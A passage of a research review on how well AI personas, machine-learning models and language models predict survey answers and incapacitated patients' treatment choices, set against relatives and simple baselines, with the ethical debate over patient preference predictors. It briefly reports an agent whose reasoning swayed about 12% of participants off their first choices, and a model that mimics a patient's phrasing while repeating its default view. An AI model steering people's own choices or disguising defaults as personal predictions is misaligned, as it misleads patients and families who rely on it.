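*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* found similar accuracy across gender, age and type of household in the Dutch panel, but its personas were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. A system can therefore have similar accuracy across demographic groups and still predict poorly for the unusual members of every group.

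The last two distortions affect predictions for everyone. The Columbia twins were more likely than their human counterparts to think that people are fair and trustworthy, more accepting of hiring algorithms, less bothered by targeted advertising, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in Opus. Its answers on politically divisive questions ranged from 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, when it was given demographics, to 0.01 too conservative, when it was given interviews and survey answers. But most versions of Opus overestimated how much participants trusted other people, while the version given only interviews underestimated it.

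Evidence of hyper-rationality is strongest on questions with correct answers. The Columbia twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their human counterparts couldn't. They also failed to reproduce some well-known quirks of human choice, such as the compromise effect, in which people favour an option more when it lies between two extremes.

In the interview study's economic games, Park and colleagues found that Opus's average choices were closer than participants' to the choices that would earn a player the most money. The difference was 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Opus was given demographics and 0.043 when it was given interviews and survey answers, so the additional information didn't help. But this error may not be hyper-rationality. In the trust game, players would have earned the most by sending all their money, but Opus sent only about half on average, which looks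 more like a default answer than a calculation of what pays best.

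## Predicting patients' treatment choices: relatives, algorithms and language models compared

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decision when an important medical choice comes up (Funer and Hempeler, 2026, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Many have never written an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept, and existing directives are often too vague to settle the choice. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to choose as the patient would have chosen, a rule that lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgment.

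*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. An algorithm used to help them would also have to predict what S would choose.

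### How often relatives are right

Researchers usually test relatives' predictions with hypothetical scenarios. People who can still decide for themselves say whether they would want a treatment, such as a ventilator after a severe stroke, and a relative predicts their answer. In a review of such studies, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives were right 68% of the time.

How good 68% accuracy is depends on how patients' answers divide. If 80% of patients would refuse a treatment, relatives who guessed at random but predicted refusal 80% of the time would also be right 68% of the time, and predicting refusal for everyone would be right 80% of the time. This may be why some researchers treat relatives' accuracy as close to chance. *Relationship Quality and Treatment Preference Knowledge*, a study of 1,075 American couples, says earlier research showed that random guesses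 match patients' wishes as often as relatives' predictions do. Smucker and colleagues used the comparison that is harder for relatives to beat, and found that predicting the most common preference for every patient was about as accurate as asking the relative the patient had chosen.

Accuracy also varies widely from one question to another. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared 667 people's beliefs about their partners' wishes with the partners' own answers, using the Swiss part of SHARE, the European survey of people aged fifty and over. 94.6% said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought they were unlikely to regain their mental capacity. Their partners predicted their answers correctly in 81.3% of cases, were wrong in 8.4%, and said they had no idea in the rest. Assuming that everyone would forgo treatment would have been 13 percentage points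 more accurate.

Partners made more mistakes on questions that divided people more. They were wrong in 27.3% of cases about resuscitation, and in 30.4% about whether their partner would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. When asked whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner, 41.8% got even the general direction wrong.

More than 80% of participants thought they knew their partner's medical wishes rather well or very well. Out of three questions, they got about half a question more right than participants who said they knew little. In the earlier research that Meier and colleagues review, couples who had discussed end-of-life care said "I don't know" less often but weren't reliably more accurate.

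Relatives probably make some errors because they project their own values onto the patient. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that relatives' own values seem to influence what they recommend for patients with dementia. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which relatives tended to choose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted.

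### An algorithm against partners in Switzerland

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to train three supervised models that predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographics, another used information that a hospital is likely to have on record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They tested each model on participants whose data they had not used to fit it.

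All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. The partners' accuracy was about 58%, according to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study. That fits Meier and colleagues' finding that partners got an average of 1.9 of the three treatment questions right.

Always predicting the most common answer is a harder baseline for the models to beat than the partners' predictions. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* gives 58.6% for people aged 58 and over in the same survey, and a weighted analysis of that age group gives 65.2%. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right roughly 59% to 65% of the time.

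| Prediction about resuscitation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Partners, with "no idea" counted as wrong | about 58% |
| "Yes" for everyone | 59–65% |
| Demographic model | above 60% |
| Partners, if "no idea" became "yes" | about 67% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The fourth row is an estimate. If 58% of partners were right and 27% were wrong, about 15% had no idea. If those partners had all said "yes", about 63% of them would have been right, raising partners' overall accuracy by about nine points. The algorithm's lead over partners would then shrink from more than twelve points to three or four. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from the algorithm always giving an answer.

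According to Code & Cure, the demographic model was more than 60% accurate and the personalized one more than 70%. The richer information may have raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points, but the figures are too rough for a more precise estimate. The hosts also report that demographics such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and values such as not wanting to be a burden. A personalized model can therefore still get most of its accuracy from facts that a person shares with many others.

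Another problem is that the answers the models learned to predict may reflect mistaken beliefs about survival. The weighted analysis, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, reports that only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after a cardiac arrest and resuscitation outside hospital is below 25%. After adjusting for other differences between respondents, those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation.

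If learning the odds had the same effect on everybody else, the share wanting resuscitation would fall from 65% to about 49%, and always guessing "yes" would be right only about half the time. The real effect could be smaller, because people who know the odds may differ in other ways. But substituted judgment means making the choice the patient would make if they could decide now. That patient would normally hear the odds from a doctor first, so a predictor could match the survey answers perfectly and still be wrong about the choice.

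### Language models and a patient's own answers

A language model could instead learn from one person's answers to medical dilemmas. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ACPAgent. In four workshops, 15 people trained the agent to speak for them in planning their future care, and they agreed with it 86.7% of the time.

ACPAgent's 86.7% is far above the 68% for relatives, but the two figures measure different things. Relatives predict an answer that the patient has given separately, whereas ACPAgent's users could see its reasoning and be persuaded by it. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success, because people may go along with what a machine suggests. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's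 first choice and the participant then adopted its view. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched only about 75% of first choices. Either figure is uncertain because there were only 15 participants.

A fairer test would record people's answers to new dilemmas before they see the agent's answers. The National University of Singapore is developing a system that could be tested this way. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system takes a person through structured scenarios to learn how much they value longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others, and how those priorities change with the circumstances. It then applies those priorities to new scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion.

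It is uncertain whether language models make good use of such answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a donated kidney and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the person's decisions, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. Some of that accuracy must come from priorities that most people share, and choosing between strangers differs from choosing for oneself. Still, the person's choices contained usable information that the language models missed. It may work better to have a language model conduct the interview and a simple fitted formula make the prediction.

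Studies of treatment choices have so far shown more about predicting average patients than about predicting individuals. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4 could predict the choices of 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report that models such as GPT-4 were about 70% accurate in earlier work that used homogeneous preferences. A model can reach that score without telling patients apart if they all want much the same thing, and Cheng and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models can predict choices that reflect real differences between people.

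### Population data or personal evidence

The idea of predicting a patient's choice by algorithm dates from 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler worked it out in detail in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would start with a large survey in which participants state their treatment preferences in many hypothetical situations and describe their demographics, health, values and relevant experiences. When a patient was incapacitated, the algorithm would estimate what similar people tend to choose. Rid and Wendler argued that the predictor would be at least as accurate as relatives for an average person, and that many patients would approve of it.

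They proposed three ways to use the prediction. It could be one thing for doctors and relatives to discuss, a weak default that stands unless a relative objects, or a strong default that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Critics replied that the survey is the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose 90% of women of S's age and background would refuse tube feeding, and so would S. The predictor would be right about her, but it would have made the same prediction if she had spent years writing about the sanctity of life, because it doesn't use her beliefs. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, which could include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and, if the patient agreed, social media posts. If S's writing suggested that she would want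 the feeding to continue, the model could predict that even though most women like her would refuse it.

The material could also include what relatives believe the patient would want, which may be the most promising part of the proposal. An algorithm could treat a relative's prediction as one cue among others and learn from other families how much weight to give it on each kind of question.

Ferrario et al. (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, describe the work since the first proposal as a race towards increasingly personalized predictors.

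### Objections that better accuracy would answer

Nathaniel Sharadin had criticised the original predictor for using population data. He objected to the personalized one because a language model's answer can change with the politeness or sophistication of the prompt. If one phrasing of the question about S produces "continue" and another produces "stop", it is hard to say which is the model's prediction. Starke and Jox also pointed out that language models can take contradictory positions. Starke later led the Swiss study, which used other machine-learning methods.

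In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend personalised prediction. They accept that these problems are real but argue that only experiments can show whether they can be overcome. They suggest combining the answers to several prompts, and note that people are sensitive to wording too. They cite interview-based predictions that were about 85% accurate as a sign of what is already possible. That figure appears to come from Park and colleagues (2024), and on the same measure, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores about 75%.

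Their earlier paper also described relatives' accuracy as hovering around chance and concluded that a personalized predictor need only be somewhat more accurate to be useful. But the Swiss data suggest that predicting "yes" for everyone is as accurate as partners are on resuscitation. A personalized predictor has to be more accurate than that to justify collecting someone's emails.

Checking the accuracy of these predictions is difficult. S can't confirm a prediction, and she never will if doctors stop the feeding. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness and give a different answer than they would have before it. Earp and colleagues propose testing relatives and algorithms on the same hypothetical scenarios, with people who can still answer. Where possible, researchers would also study people close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from older data with what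 these people say shortly before losing it and after any recovery. This second test would be much more informative, because a healthy person imagining a ventilator may not want what the same person wants when seriously ill. The 68% figure for relatives also comes from hypothetical scenarios, so it has the same weakness.

### Objections that would survive perfect accuracy

In the strongest version of the argument about evidence, which Earp and colleagues associate with the philosopher Stephen John, a decision for S should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered herself. If S had refused tube feeding, it would not have been because most women of her age refuse it. Someone who refuses it for her because of that statistic may therefore make the choice she would have made, but is not acting on her reasons, however often such statistics are right.

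This objection has much more force against a strong default than against a prediction that the family discusses, because in a discussion her parents can weigh the statistic against what they know of her beliefs. The objection also applies to relatives, since a husband who reasons that "nobody her age would want this" is also using population data, but from a worse sample.

Personal data overcome the objection only if the model uses them to make its prediction. A fine-tuned model may fall back on the view most common in its original training data while imitating the patient's phrasing, and a family could easily take the familiar style as a sign that the prediction is accurate. The Columbia twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the participant than to the participant's own. One could test S's predictor by swapping in another patient's emails and checking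 whether the prediction changes.

Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasoning behind their preferences, and that this understanding comes from a shared history with the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that the argument depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't always form preferences by reasoning.

People can also care about who decides for them. Ruth might want her husband to decide even if she knew an algorithm would predict her wishes better. Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalized predictor could estimate such preferences too. But if someone objects to being predicted at all, a prediction that she wouldn't mind doesn't address her objection.

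Funer and Hempeler object that a prediction, however accurate, is not a decision. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that writing an advance directive is an act of choosing as well as evidence of what someone wants. Similarly, if a program could predict with certainty that Ruth would leave her house to her sister, the sister still wouldn't inherit it unless Ruth signed a will. Funer and Hempeler therefore put a patient's expressed wishes first, inferences about what the patient would want second, and the patient's best interests last, for cases where nobody knows what the patient would want.

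That ranking puts directives above predictions, but it doesn't put relatives above algorithms, because a relative without instructions from the patient is also inferring what the patient would want. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when no directive exists. Their practical complaint is that enthusiasm for prediction draws attention away from tools that would help more people write directives.

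Ballantyne and Style suggest that a predictor could draft a directive while the person is still well, for them to correct and approve. Their approval would turn the prediction into a choice, and their corrections would show where the model was wrong. But one participant in the ACPAgent workshops said that the agent had given her words for what she was feeling, and Choo points out that a system that supplies the words also shapes them. The risk is that people would approve a draft too readily, and it would then record the model's prediction rather than their own choice.

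An essay on BMJ Blogs argues that predictors could honour a patient's identity and make the decision less of a burden for the family. It doesn't claim that they protect autonomy, which it says involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. The relief for families is plausible but unproven, and some critics expect predictors to add to the burden. A husband who overrules an algorithm, or follows one that his wife's parents distrust, may feel worse than if he had never consulted it.

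### Patients who change their minds

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' wishes about the end of life stay the same over time and as their health changes, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. These changes limit how accurate any predictor can be, and the limit depends on why people change. If 30% of yes-or-no answers differed on a second asking, purely from inconsistency, and every question were equally prone to it, a predictor that knew everyone's settled view would match about 82% of answers. The Swiss algorithm's 70.6% would then be about 11 percentage points below the highest possible accuracy, rather than 29.

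If people change because illness has taught them something, their old answers are out of date rather than noisy. A model trained on S's emails from her early twenties would then predict what she would have chosen at that age, and more emails from the same years wouldn't help. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old material that no longer reflects their values, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago. A relative who was there during the illness may have seen the change happen, and studies that give healthy couples hypothetical scenarios can't measure that advantage. Directives also go out of date, though the person who signed one had the chance to revise it.
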